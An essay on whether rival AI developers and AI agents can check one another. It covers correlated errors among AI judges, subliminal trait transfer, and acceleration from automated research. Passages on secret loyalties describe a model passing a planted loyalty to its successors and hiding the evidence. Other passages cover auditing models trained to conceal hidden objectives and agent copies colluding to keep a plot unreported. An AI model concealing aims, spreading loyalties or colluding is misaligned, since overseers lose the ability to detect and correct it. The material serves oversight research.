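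The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. By a standard formula, a panel of *k* judges with average correlation *r* is equivalent to *k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) independent votes. Nine judges are therefore equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes, and even an unlimited number of similar judges would be equivalent to only about 2.6. The panel was right 72.0 percent of the time, and the best single model was right 71.8 percent of the time.

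Choosing judges from different companies didn't solve the problem. The two most similar judges were Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, with a correlation of 0.60. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each developer, the panel's worth fell to 1.9 votes. By a rougher estimate, ten human annotators were worth four to six votes. People may therefore be useful auditors even where a model is more accurate, because they make different mistakes.

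Kohli's task is narrow, and some of its sentences are ambiguous. But Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, had already found a similar pattern on a much larger scale. They compared 349 models on 12,032 multiple-choice questions from one public leaderboard and 71 models on 14,042 questions from another. For each pair of models, they measured how often the two chose the same wrong answer on questions both got wrong. The average was 42 percent on the first leaderboard, compared with 13 percent for random guessing, and 60 percent on the second, compared with 33 percent for guessing.

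Kim and colleagues also looked for the causes of this similarity. Models from the same company or with the same underlying architecture were more alike, but accuracy mattered too. On the second leaderboard, a shared developer was associated with about 2 percentage points more agreement, while an increase of one standard deviation in one model's accuracy was associated with more than 5. So shared origins may explain less of the similarity than improvements in accuracy do. Two companies with no founders in common might still produce similar models if those models become good at the same things by learning from much the same text.

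The researchers then simulated a job market with 20 models, 60 résumés and 30 job descriptions. Each employer interviewed the quarter of applicants that its model ranked highest. If 20 employers chose applicants at random, almost every applicant would get at least one interview. When each employer instead used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 percent of applicants got none. Similarly, 20 similar auditors could all miss the same flaw.

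AI judges also seem to favor models that resemble them. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) measured resemblance as (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement), where chance agreement is what two unrelated models with the same accuracies as the pair would show. Nine models judged other models' written answers to 8,707 questions without seeing the correct answers. Every judge gave higher marks to models more similar to itself, even after adjusting for accuracy. For example, a large model from the Chinese company Alibaba marked 71 percent of the answers from a smaller model in the same family as correct, and 67 percent of those from a Meta model, although the Meta model did better on multiple-choice versions of the questions, by 51 percent to 41.

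In a separate comparison of 130 models, Goel and colleagues found that the errors of different developers' models grew more alike as models became more capable. This is their most worrying result, because people will rely on AI judges most when models' mistakes are too subtle for people to spot. The researchers had no way to make a model less similar without also changing its abilities, so they couldn't show that similarity itself causes the favoritism.

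Newer work extends these findings to other tasks. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared predictions from GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with typically 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models answered a legal question wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84 percent of the questions, below the best single model's 90 percent, although at least one of the 15 answered correctly on 98 percent.

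Other results suggest more independence. In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), Claude and Gemini had the best scores on a set of 62 tasks, and their error patterns were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.12, while the weaker models failed alike. Kohli had found Claude and Gemini to be the most similar pair, so it seems that two companies' models can be good checks on each other for one kind of problem and poor ones for another. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) found that a model of the same size from another family caught errors as well as a much stronger model did on a broad test of knowledge, but the stronger model did better on a trivia test. *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) found that newer OpenAI and Google models agreed with each other more than their predecessors had when rating corporate disclosures, but still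 differed substantially on most measures.

Diversity is also only part of what makes a good second checker. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, asked how often two models both accept the same false claim. If the models wrongly accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and their errors have correlation *ρ*, the answer is

*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

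For two of the auditors with the shared blind spot, this gives 0.04 + 0.44 × 0.16, or about 11 percent. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models using probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity instead of its written answer. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate of shared error fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. With another type, the rate rose slightly. The rate for individual pairs ranged from 0.5 to 29 percent, so testing particular pairs is a better way to choose a checker than assuming that a different family is enough.

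### Do the models also think alike?

Questions with one right answer are a poor way to measure whether models share tastes and assumptions. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave more than 70 models 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a slogan or a metaphor, and collected 50 answers per model to each. They converted the answers into numerical representations of meaning and measured how close these were. The average similarity between the answers of two different models ranged from 71 to 82 percent. Models from separate companies sometimes used the same phrases, and most compared time to a river when asked for a metaphor about it.

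Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that two answers to the same request will resemble each other whatever ideas they contain. They measured pairs of answers that expressed different ideas and found that 20 to 32 percent passed the 80 percent similarity mark that the original study treated as a sign of convergence. The original study's pairs passed it two to three times as often, so some of the similarity was real. However, neither team compared the models with a matched group of people, who might also give similar answers. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that the evidence doesn't settle the question. They also found that changing the prompt made the answers more varied, which suggests that models can produce a wider range of answers than they first give.

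For mutual checks, the studies of errors therefore matter more than those of slogans. Two auditors can write alike and still notice different faults.

### How models inherit from one another

Companies also give their models a common origin directly through distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. A model trained on a competitor's answers can pick up the competitor's mistakes along with its skills. Musk testified in spring 2026 that xAI had done this to some extent with OpenAI's models, according to Semafor's *Elon Musk admits xAI distilled OpenAI models* (2026). TechRound reports that he also said AI companies generally distill one another's models. If he is right, knowing which company built a model doesn't reliably show where its habits came from.

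Some traits may pass from one model to another through data that seems unrelated to them. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud and colleagues (2025) told a "teacher" model that it loved owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They filtered the sequences to remove any reference to owls and trained a "student" model on the rest. The student then named owls as its favorite animal much more often. The effect was reliable when teacher and student started from the same base model, but the researchers found little sign of it when the base models were unrelated.

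*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation. Telling a model to love owls shifts its internal activity in a particular direction. This shift slightly changes the numbers the model writes, and a student model trained on those numbers acquires the same shift. In a student with a different base model, the same direction means something else, so the numbers carry no useful signal for it.

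Later experiments make that boundary less clear. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) used small models whose shared history they could control. When teacher and student were the same model, 97 percent of students showed a stronger preference for the animal than any student in a comparison group, and the typical increase in the probability of naming it was 35 percentage points. When teacher and student had different architectures, only 14 percent of students did, and their typical increase was 2.5 points. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes a method that works across different base models. A person selects existing examples of better and worse answers that together favor a hidden trait, such as flattery. Training on those examples strengthened the trait in four models unrelated to the one used to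 select them.

Researchers still dispute how general the effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a training method that adjusts a small set of added weights, but Tang and colleagues also produced it without LoRA. Nobody has shown that a complicated disposition, such as a secret loyalty to one person, would spread this way as easily as a liking for owls. If it did, the riskiest auditor for a model would be another model built on the same base. A company that checks its models only with its own other models would be making that choice. A rival's model would be safer, unless the rival had trained it on the first company's output.

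### What is to be said for similar rivals

Common origins seem to have sharpened the personal rivalries between these companies. Karen Hao (2026), in *《今こそ知りたい！》上場間近のAI企業･アンソロピック､設立のきっかけとなった｢オープンAIの内紛｣とは？*, attributes Amodei's departure from OpenAI to a deep conflict with Altman over the safety of superintelligent AI. Musk sued OpenAI, to which he had given $38 million, for what he called a betrayal of its nonprofit mission. People with such grievances already have a reason to look for each other's faults. The lawsuit also made some facts public when OpenAI's lawyer got Musk to admit to the distillation.

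But hostility only gives rivals a motive to check each other. It doesn't remove a blind spot they share, and it may add to the pressure to hurry. Murgia's *Can AI's leaders really put aside rivalry for the common good?* (2026) argues that the schism between OpenAI and Anthropic led to a race to build ever more powerful models. Reuters' *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026) similarly suggests that without their rivalry the boom in generative AI might not have come so soon.

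Similar companies also understand each other's work. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, their researchers already knew what scheming and jailbreaks were and how to look for them. A bank regulator or a human rights group would have needed months to learn this. Such expertise is most useful for finding faults that the field already recognizes. Outsiders' unfamiliarity with the field could help them find faults that nobody in it has thought of, so the best panel of auditors would probably include both AI developers and outsiders.

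Shared norms can also make safety agreements easier to reach. Pho and Waldron (August 2026) reported in *OpenAI workers ditched their boss' politics for Anthropic's* that OpenAI employees' political donations had aligned with their competitor's positions instead of their own leaders'. Employees who think this way could push both companies toward the same precautions, and would be likely to trust each other's reports. But shared norms could also make it easier for the companies to agree on things that suit them and harm everyone else. Whether such closeness helps the public therefore depends partly on whether outsiders can see what the companies agree to.

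### Are Chinese and open-weight developers more independent?

Chinese developers have different owners from American ones and answer to a different government. Microsoft can't pressure them as a shareholder, and the Pentagon can't threaten them with the loss of its contracts. Chinese and American companies also have an obvious motive to expose faults in each other's models. In this sense, Chinese developers are the American companies' most independent rivals, although a Chinese company may be no freer to criticize its own government's use of AI than an American one is to ignore the Pentagon.

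The models differ less than their owners do. Chinese developers build transformers with the same published training methods and train them on many of the same web pages. In Kohli's panel, the errors of a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek were among the most typical, and removing that model slightly increased the number of independent votes. Jiang and colleagues found that a DeepSeek model's open-ended answers were almost as similar to those of OpenAI's GPT-4o (81 percent) as to those of a model from Alibaba (82 percent).

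Distillation is one possible reason. In a joint advisory of September 2026, three US security agencies (the NSA, CISA and FBI) accuse DeepSeek, Alibaba and four other companies of extracting billions of tokens, or pieces of text, from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. The agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate and useful research technique, but call these campaigns the core of the companies' development strategy. If they are right about the scale, a Chinese model may combine traits from all four American model families, which would make it a weaker independent check on any of them.

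Open-weight models, many of which are Chinese, add a different kind of independence. A university or a small country could examine such a model's internal activity and then use the model to audit a frontier developer, without help from one of that developer's rivals. But popular open-weight models also become the base for thousands of others. Auditors who each adapt the same model would quite possibly share a blind spot, even if they had separate owners and budgets.

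## What happens to the balance when AI builds the next AI?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all use their current models to help build the next ones. *Automated AI research* means AI systems doing the research and engineering that produces their successors. Its most complete form is recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and trains its successor without human help. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says the company has not reached that point and might never do so.

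Even partial automation of AI development could upset the balance among developers. It could turn a small lead in time into a large lead in capability, and it could remove the employees who can now refuse an order, object to it or report it.

### From a lead in time to a lead in capability

*Could a company overpower nations?* (Cotra, 2026) starts from the idea that people will increasingly need AI to protect them from AI, for example to patch software before attackers' AI finds the flaws, or to stop armed drones. This dependence is less dangerous while several companies sell comparable systems, as they do now, with the leaders only a few months apart. But if AI greatly speeds up AI research, a lead of a few months will amount to far more progress. A company slightly ahead when AI matches human researchers could soon have systems that neither its rivals' AI nor ordinary institutions could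 withstand. A government might then have to rely on that company's AI for protection against the company itself.

The capability lead is the pace of progress multiplied by the delay between the two companies. The best score on Epoch AI's index has been rising by 14 points a year, so a three-month delay means a lead of 3.5 points. At ten times that pace, the same delay would mean a lead of 35 points, or two and a half years of progress at the present rate.

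| Pace of progress | Index points a year | Value of a three-month lead | Delay that would keep the lead at 3.5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent trend | 14 | 3.5 points | 3 months |
| Twice as fast | 28 | 7 points | 6½ weeks |
| Three times | 42 | 10.5 points | 1 month |
| Ten times | 140 | 35 points | 9 days |

This calculation assumes that both companies follow the same path three months apart, and that each speeds up once its own models are good enough. If the pace rose tenfold, the gap would widen from 3.5 to 35 points over three months and stay there. If the leader's progress later fell back to the old rate, the follower would narrow the gap to 3.5 points again within three months. So the large lead could be temporary, and its importance would depend on what the leader did while it lasted. The calculation also assumes that index points mean the same thing far above today's scores,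 and nobody knows how many points would let one company overpower another.

The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein offer a way to think about that temporary lead in a draft on what they call the polarity problem. They imagine two AI systems that seek power, the second of which lags behind the first. The first system prepares an attack that would permanently disempower the other, and the second prepares a defense. The first one wins if

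attack time < lag + defense time.

The time each system takes to become powerful drops out of the formula if it is the same for both. Cotra thinks a great deal depends on that speed, and it could still matter because faster AI would probably also shorten the preparations for attack and defense. Suppose that an attack takes 200 days to prepare, a defense takes 30, and the lag is 90. The defense is ready on day 120, 80 days before the attack. If AI makes both preparations ten times as fast while the lag stays the same, the attack comes on day 20 and the defense isn't ready until day 93. The second system would have to be less than 17 days behind to defend itself in time.

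The formula is pessimistic because it assumes the defender can't begin until its own AI has caught up. Real defenders can do some of the work earlier, using weaker AI to find flaws that people can patch before a stronger attacker tries to use them. According to Anthropic, its Mythos Preview model found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities in important software within weeks, so patching them became the slow step.

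### When the feedback accelerates and when it fades

Better AI can do more research, which produces better AI. But improvements tend to get harder to find. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, ask which effect would be stronger if AI did all AI research while the supply of chips stayed the same.

The answer depends largely on the returns to research, usually written *r*. This is the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort to date doubles. Doubling efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. If those researchers are the only input that matters, each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the one before.

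If *r* = 2 and the first doubling takes six months, the next three take about 4.2, 3 and 2.1 months, and progress accelerates until it approaches some physical limit. If *r* = 0.5, the next three take 12, 24 and 48 months, and the feedback fades. If *r* is exactly 1, every doubling takes six months.

Eth and Davidson conclude that past rates of improvement in AI algorithms are consistent with returns high enough for acceleration. They examine two obstacles that the simple formula leaves out: training a new model from scratch takes months, and researchers often need a lot of computing power to test an idea. Adding AI researchers doesn't directly remove either obstacle. But better algorithms reduce the time and computing power needed for training and experiments, so Eth and Davidson still think a runaway feedback loop is possible.

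In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) add two more factors: the size of the initial speed-up from automation and the distance to the limits of efficient computing. They estimate a 60 percent chance that full automation would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20 percent chance that it would compress more than ten. By these estimates, the last row of the table above is possible but unlikely, and the row before it is more likely than not.

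These figures apply only once AI can do all the research, and forecasters disagree about when that will be. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil gives about a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, and Daniel Kokotajlo gives more than 50 percent. They agree that even the lower figure calls for a serious plan.

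### Who would decide how much power others keep?

*AGI and World Government* (Forethought, 2026), by the philosopher William MacAskill, argues that if one project pulled far enough ahead, others would keep only as much power as it allowed them. The leading project might share its models or hand them over to elected leaders, but it would be free not to. How likely a project is to gain such a lead depends on how fast progress becomes, how long it lasts and how much the project needs from outsiders. A company that can improve its AI on the chips it already owns is harder to restrain than one that needs new chips every few months.

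MacAskill thinks a private company is the least likely kind of project to end up in this position. Its home government starts with much greater force, can monitor the company and can take it over, as Christiano also expected. Other countries could threaten a government-led project with war or withhold equipment it needs to make chips.

All of these counterweights require a government to notice and decide in time. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) illustrates the difficulty by replaying the twentieth century at ten times its speed. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. Officials with better AI advisers could decide faster, but legislatures and courts would still need much of the time they take now. Proposed speed limits on AI development are partly meant to give them that time.

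### Employees as a check

A frontier developer still depends on hundreds of scarce specialists, which gives them power over it, and employees in the industry have sometimes used this power. In 2018, after thousands of Google employees protested a Pentagon contract to analyze drone footage, the company let the contract expire. In 2026, employees of all the major Western developers asked the US government to support an international effort on tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark put the number of signatories at about 1,337. They included chief scientists and chief executives, so this was not mainly a case of staff opposing management.

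Employees don't always use their power to restrain the people at the top. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. Altman was back within days, and the employees had overruled the board that was supposed to supervise him. Individual employees also have less power than a whole workforce. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026, for reasons that remain in dispute.

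Automation can weaken this check even if nobody intends it to. Skilled employees cost far more than AI agents that can do the same work, and at some point people may only slow the agents down. A company that keeps its employees involved out of loyalty or caution may fall behind competitors that don't. Even employees who keep their jobs gradually lose track of a project when agents do most of the work. The last humans with much influence would probably be executives, senior research directors and a few government officials.

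Such a small group is easier to bribe, threaten or mislead than a large workforce. Today, dozens or hundreds of people see some part of a major release, and several see even a small change. Someone who wants to alter a model secretly has to deceive or recruit some of them. An outsider who wants to take over a developer also needs its staff to keep working, but might not need them if the company were automated. Boards, regulators and journalists would also learn less, because much of what they know comes from employees. If AI also wrote the logs and incident reports, the remaining executives could control most of what outsiders learned.

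There are early signs of this loss of contact. By May 2026, Claude had written more than 80 percent of the code Anthropic was adding to its codebase. One employee told the company that work used to run on small favors between colleagues, and that each request to Claude now is "a lost bid for human collaboration". At OpenAI, several teams that held office hours to help researchers fix their experiments saw attendance fall in 2026, and one team stopped holding them. The researchers presumably got faster help from agents, but people also find out what their colleagues are doing through conversations like these.

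Automation could strengthen the check for a while. If each employee can direct more work, a company may profit from hiring more of them, especially to choose goals and judge results. It could also assign thousands of AI agents to examine changes, keep records and raise alarms, which would give it more internal scrutiny than it could afford with people alone. However, whoever controls those agents' instructions could tell them to stop, whereas an executive who tells 500 engineers to keep quiet can't be sure all of them will.

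### Secret loyalties

The most direct way to exploit a shortage of human witnesses would be to build an AI that secretly serves its maker. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines how a small group could use AI to seize power. Even dictators have depended on soldiers and officials who might refuse to obey, and AI that replaced those people would remove that obstacle. Davidson and colleagues are concerned about AI workforces openly loyal to an institution's leaders, about exclusive access to the most powerful systems, and about secret loyalties.

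Automated research makes secret loyalties more dangerous because one generation of AI could pass them to the next. An executive or an intruder with access to training would first have to put the loyalty into one model. The company would then use that model to write training data for its successor, grade the successor's answers and review the code that trains it. At each step, the model could try to pass on the loyalty and hide the evidence. The successor might do the same for the model after it, and eventually an army or a ministry might deploy a descendant of the first model. The person who planted the loyalty would need to succeed only once, when the models still seemed too weak for anyone to check them carefully.

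It is unclear how reliably a model could pass a loyalty on to its successors. New training can erase old dispositions, and the loyalty would have to survive every generation. The experiments on subliminal learning offer limited guidance because they mostly involved simple preferences. A model deliberately trying to pass on a loyalty could use more direct methods than number sequences, but these would leave more evidence for a reviewer to find.

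In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether auditors could find hidden aims like these. They trained a model to exploit known biases in the systems that score AI answers, and to conceal that it was doing so. They then gave it to four teams that didn't know its aim. Three teams found the aim, but the fourth, which could only question the model and had no access to its weights or training data, did not. A rival company that tests a commercial model from outside has the same limited access.

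In July 2025, Anthropic's *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* described giving a similar model to an AI auditor. A single investigation found the aim 13 percent of the time, and combining the results of many investigations raised this to 42 percent. Today's auditors are much more capable, but so are the models they would have to audit. The tests were also favorable, since everyone taking part knew there was something to find. A loyalty that appeared only during a real political crisis would be harder to detect, because testers can't easily stage a convincing one. The best protection may be a secure record of who changed the training process and how.

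### How much has AI research sped up?

Most of the evidence on pace comes from the companies themselves. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its agents completed without human help 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours in October, up from 23 percent in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13 to 35 percent, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). Success rates ranged from 79 percent for monitoring training runs to 25 percent for writing the code that runs finished models for users. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports OpenAI's view that humans are still central to AI development.

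These percentages measure how much work researchers can delegate, not how fast AI improves. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) counted 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday in the company's research organization, but cautioned that overall progress probably wouldn't keep pace with such measures. Agents were doing very little high-level planning, and more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the preceding six months had needed human intervention.

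Anthropic's figures have the same problem. Its typical engineer added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In an analysis published by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, its researcher Thomas Kwa explains why eight times as much code doesn't mean research is eight times as fast. If half of a project is work other than coding that nobody can skip or speed up, even instant coding would only double the project's speed.

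METR also measured progress from inside Anthropic, where its staff spent eleven weeks with access to internal data for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). They estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025 (see Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). On Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, progress was 1.9 times the earlier pace, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the current acceleration.

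*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the change. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration in the coming year. But different ways of analyzing the benchmarks gave results from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and the estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

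The result matters because Anthropic has set a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". To meet it, progress must be twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI must be a plausible cause. In November the company told investors that it might reach the threshold imminently. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) thinks the company already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged that Anthropic's mid-July models posed little catastrophic risk but had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

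Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported in October 2026 that its AI progress had not sped up significantly, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company attributed an unusually high score by its Gemini 4 Argon model to more computing power and organizational investment. Yet in an interview published on November 29, its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains, as The News International reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*. Kavukcuoglu may have meant any use of AI in building its successors, which would make the two statements compatible, because such use can be important without making progress faster than before.

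If Anthropic were improving at twice the old pace and Google at the old pace, Anthropic would gain 3.5 index points on Google every three months. Released models don't show any developer pulling away like this, since OpenAI tied with Anthropic's best public model within about a week. But Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic's acceleration is much clearer when unreleased models are included. The balance could therefore begin to shift while public scores still look stable.

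### Why the balance might survive

Computing power is the most important limit on a runaway lead. AI agents that do research need chips to run and more chips for their experiments, and OpenAI expects compute to matter more as other bottlenecks disappear. Chips also come from outside companies, which gives suppliers and governments leverage over a developer. They would have little control over improvements in software alone. But limited computing power also favors whichever developer already has the most chips. Heavy use of agents is also expensive and can cost as much as $23,000 a day for one OpenAI researcher, according to Udinmwen.

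A shortage of new chips might slow progress less than it seems. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* used trends from early 2025 to estimate that the number of AI systems companies could run at a given level of ability was growing 25-fold a year. Additional chips contributed a factor of about 2.5, and more efficient software a factor of about 10. If the supply of chips stopped growing, software improvements alone would still allow tenfold growth a year, as long as researchers could keep finding them without more computing power for experiments. Whether researchers could do so is the main point in dispute.

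Falling costs spread AI to more actors. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Epoch AI, September 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. Scoring 75 percent on a PhD-level science test cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025, and four hundredths of a cent less than 18 months later. A university, a small country or a new company can soon afford capabilities that only the leading developers had before. Open-weight models also spread AI, and the best are only some months behind the leading models.

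Even so, people with cheap access to last year's AI abilities may still lack this year's. If open-weight models are six months behind, they trail by 7 index points at the recent pace of progress and by 70 at ten times that pace. The spread of AI abilities preserves a balance only if followers catch up faster as the leader speeds up, or if older AI is good enough for defense. Older AI could realistically be good enough in areas such as software security, where a defender can fix a flaw permanently.

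Automated research may also remove some of the ways that other companies catch up with a leader. Companies now learn from a leader by hiring its employees, reading its papers and training their models on its models' answers. If a leader kept its best AI for its own research, competitors would have no answers from it to train on, and if agents did the research, few employees could take the ideas elsewhere. Cotra therefore suggests requiring companies to sell any model they use internally, and to train their models to put obeying the law ahead of obeying the company. She is less hopeful about keeping several companies equally advanced, since this is hard to arrange and closer competition leaves less time for safety work. An outside party would have to verify compliance with either rule.

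### What to measure

The delay before followers match the leader is more informative than the gap in their scores. If progress doubles in speed and the delay halves, the gap in capability stays the same. If the delay stays the same, the gap doubles, and if the delay grows, the leader is pulling away. Evaluators would have to measure the delay for companies' best internal models as well as their products, because a growing difference between internal models and products would be a warning sign.

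Another useful measure is how quickly software improves for a fixed amount of computing power. Doubling times that keep shrinking would suggest that the feedback is overcoming diminishing returns, while steady or lengthening ones would suggest that recent gains came mainly from extra chips or a one-time benefit of automation. Staff surveys can't answer this question. In May, METR (2026) found that an Anthropic survey of how employees used its models gave little evidence about the level of risk, partly because people find it hard to judge their own speed-up.

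In *Six milestones for AI automation*, Cotra (2026) counts AI research as fully automated when the leading company could dismiss all its technical staff and slow its progress by less than 25 percent. That slowdown also indicates how much those employees could achieve by refusing to work. It is a weaker guide to their ability to expose wrongdoing, which depends on how many people can see a change to a model before its release and how many of them could stop it.

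Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure. Companies also have reasons to hide other measurements. Anthropic described its redactions to METR's assessment as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". In the racing model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, knowing a rival's progress can make teams less careful. But companies could already publish how many people can stop a release, because that number would give competitors nothing to copy and no reason to hurry.

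## Would many AI agents check one another or collude?

A company that replaces most of its researchers with AI agents could assign other agents to watch them. In the wider economy, agents working for banks, customers, regulators and rival developers will deal with each other constantly, and each will often have a reason to expose another's mistakes or fraud. The hope is that agents with enough different tasks and owners would find it hard to band together against others, as Madison expected of people in a large republic.

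The main objection is that Madison's scheme depends on people being separate and individually weak. An ambitious official has to recruit others, any of whom might refuse or reveal the plan, but an AI agent gets a helper whenever someone, or the agent itself, starts another copy. The copies have the same dispositions, can read the same notes and can act as a single agent.

Suppose a plot needs 20 participants, and each has a 10 percent chance of reporting it. If they decide independently, the chance that nobody reports it is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 percent. With 50 participants, it is about half a percent. But if the participants are copies that always decide alike, the chance of silence stays at 90 percent however many there are.

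However, copies of the same AI aren't necessarily allies. They have the same dispositions, but two copies with different tasks, owners and memories may have incompatible aims. Each can also predict the other's moves unusually well. Experiments now cover copies with a common task, copies with conflicting tasks, and agents from different developers.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) sorts the failures of groups of AI agents into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. Agents miscoordinate when they share a goal but fail to work together, come into conflict when their goals differ, and collude when they cooperate in a way that harms others. Mutual checks can fail in all three ways, because agents may do nothing about a fault, fight each other, or side with the agents they are supposed to watch.

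### Leaving it to another agent

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, gave the same jobs to a single agent and to a team of nine, in which a manager divided the work among eight coders. All the agents ran the same Claude model. One job was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 a patient. The agents had to choose between safety and cost, because no program could meet both targets. Each treatment cost $4,000, so treating 27 of the 28 cases among the 100 test patients, the fewest that would meet the 95 percent target, would already bring the average to $1,080.

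With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases that the team's programs caught was 59 percentage points lower than the share the single agent's programs caught. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the two weakest. But more capable models don't always make worse teams. When the job was to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17 points.

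The researchers suspected diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. They had another model read the agents' records and note whether any agent tested the finished program, discovered it would harm patients, and tried to fix it. Teams did all three less often. The table shows how much several arrangements improved on the basic team, on average across models, and how much of that improvement these behaviors explain.

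| Arrangement | Extra sepsis cases caught | Share explained by testing, discovering and fixing |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24 points | 84% |
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 points (not statistically significant) | 74% |
| Team with a written safety document | 15 points | 6% |
| Team with a safety lead | 26 points | 76% |
| Team with both a lead and a document | 32 points | 62% |

Review by other agents did not reliably close the gap, even when the reviewers were supposed to consider the safety of the whole system. This was true whether the coders reviewed each other, the manager reviewed everyone or each coder had a dedicated reviewer. Telling every coder that they were personally responsible for safety also failed. Making one coder responsible for safety and letting that coder change any part of the program worked much better. Madison thought that officials needed both the means and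 a personal motive to resist encroachment, and this coder had something like both.

These results come only from Claude models. In the news task, the three behaviors consistently explained part of the gap for just one of the five models, so diffusion of responsibility is probably not the only cause.

A check often depends on one agent that knows something the others don't. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a test in which four agents discussed two options, such as job candidates, and then voted. The facts they all knew favored the wrong option, while facts that only individual agents knew favored the right one. Groups running Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85 percent of the time. Groups running the other models did so 17 to 36 percent of the time, although one agent with all the facts was nearly always right. If one agent had seen misconduct,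 most groups running the other models would therefore have ignored its report or never received one.

### Personal agents that share resources

The agents in those teams all worked for one employer. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) gave each user a separate agent, which is closer to the hoped-for arrangement of many agents with many owners. In 77 scenarios, users shared a scarce resource, such as a computing budget or a clinic's calendar. The researchers compared teams of personal agents with a single coordinator serving everyone, using up to five models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba.

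The teams did worse than the coordinator in all four types of scenario. In scenarios where researchers shared a computing budget, teams of Claude Opus 5 agents achieved 30 percent of the best possible result, and the coordinator achieved 64 percent. Teams that couldn't send messages achieved 7 percent. Larger teams were also more passive. The share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that ever did anything fell from 66 percent in teams of four to 10 percent in teams of sixteen.

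Lack of information was only part of the problem. In the clinic scenarios, agents had to find appointments for urgent patients by moving routine ones, and the facts about a patient sometimes arrived over several calls. In 80 percent of the cases where Opus 5 teams failed to get such a patient a timely appointment, at least one agent had learned every relevant fact by the end.

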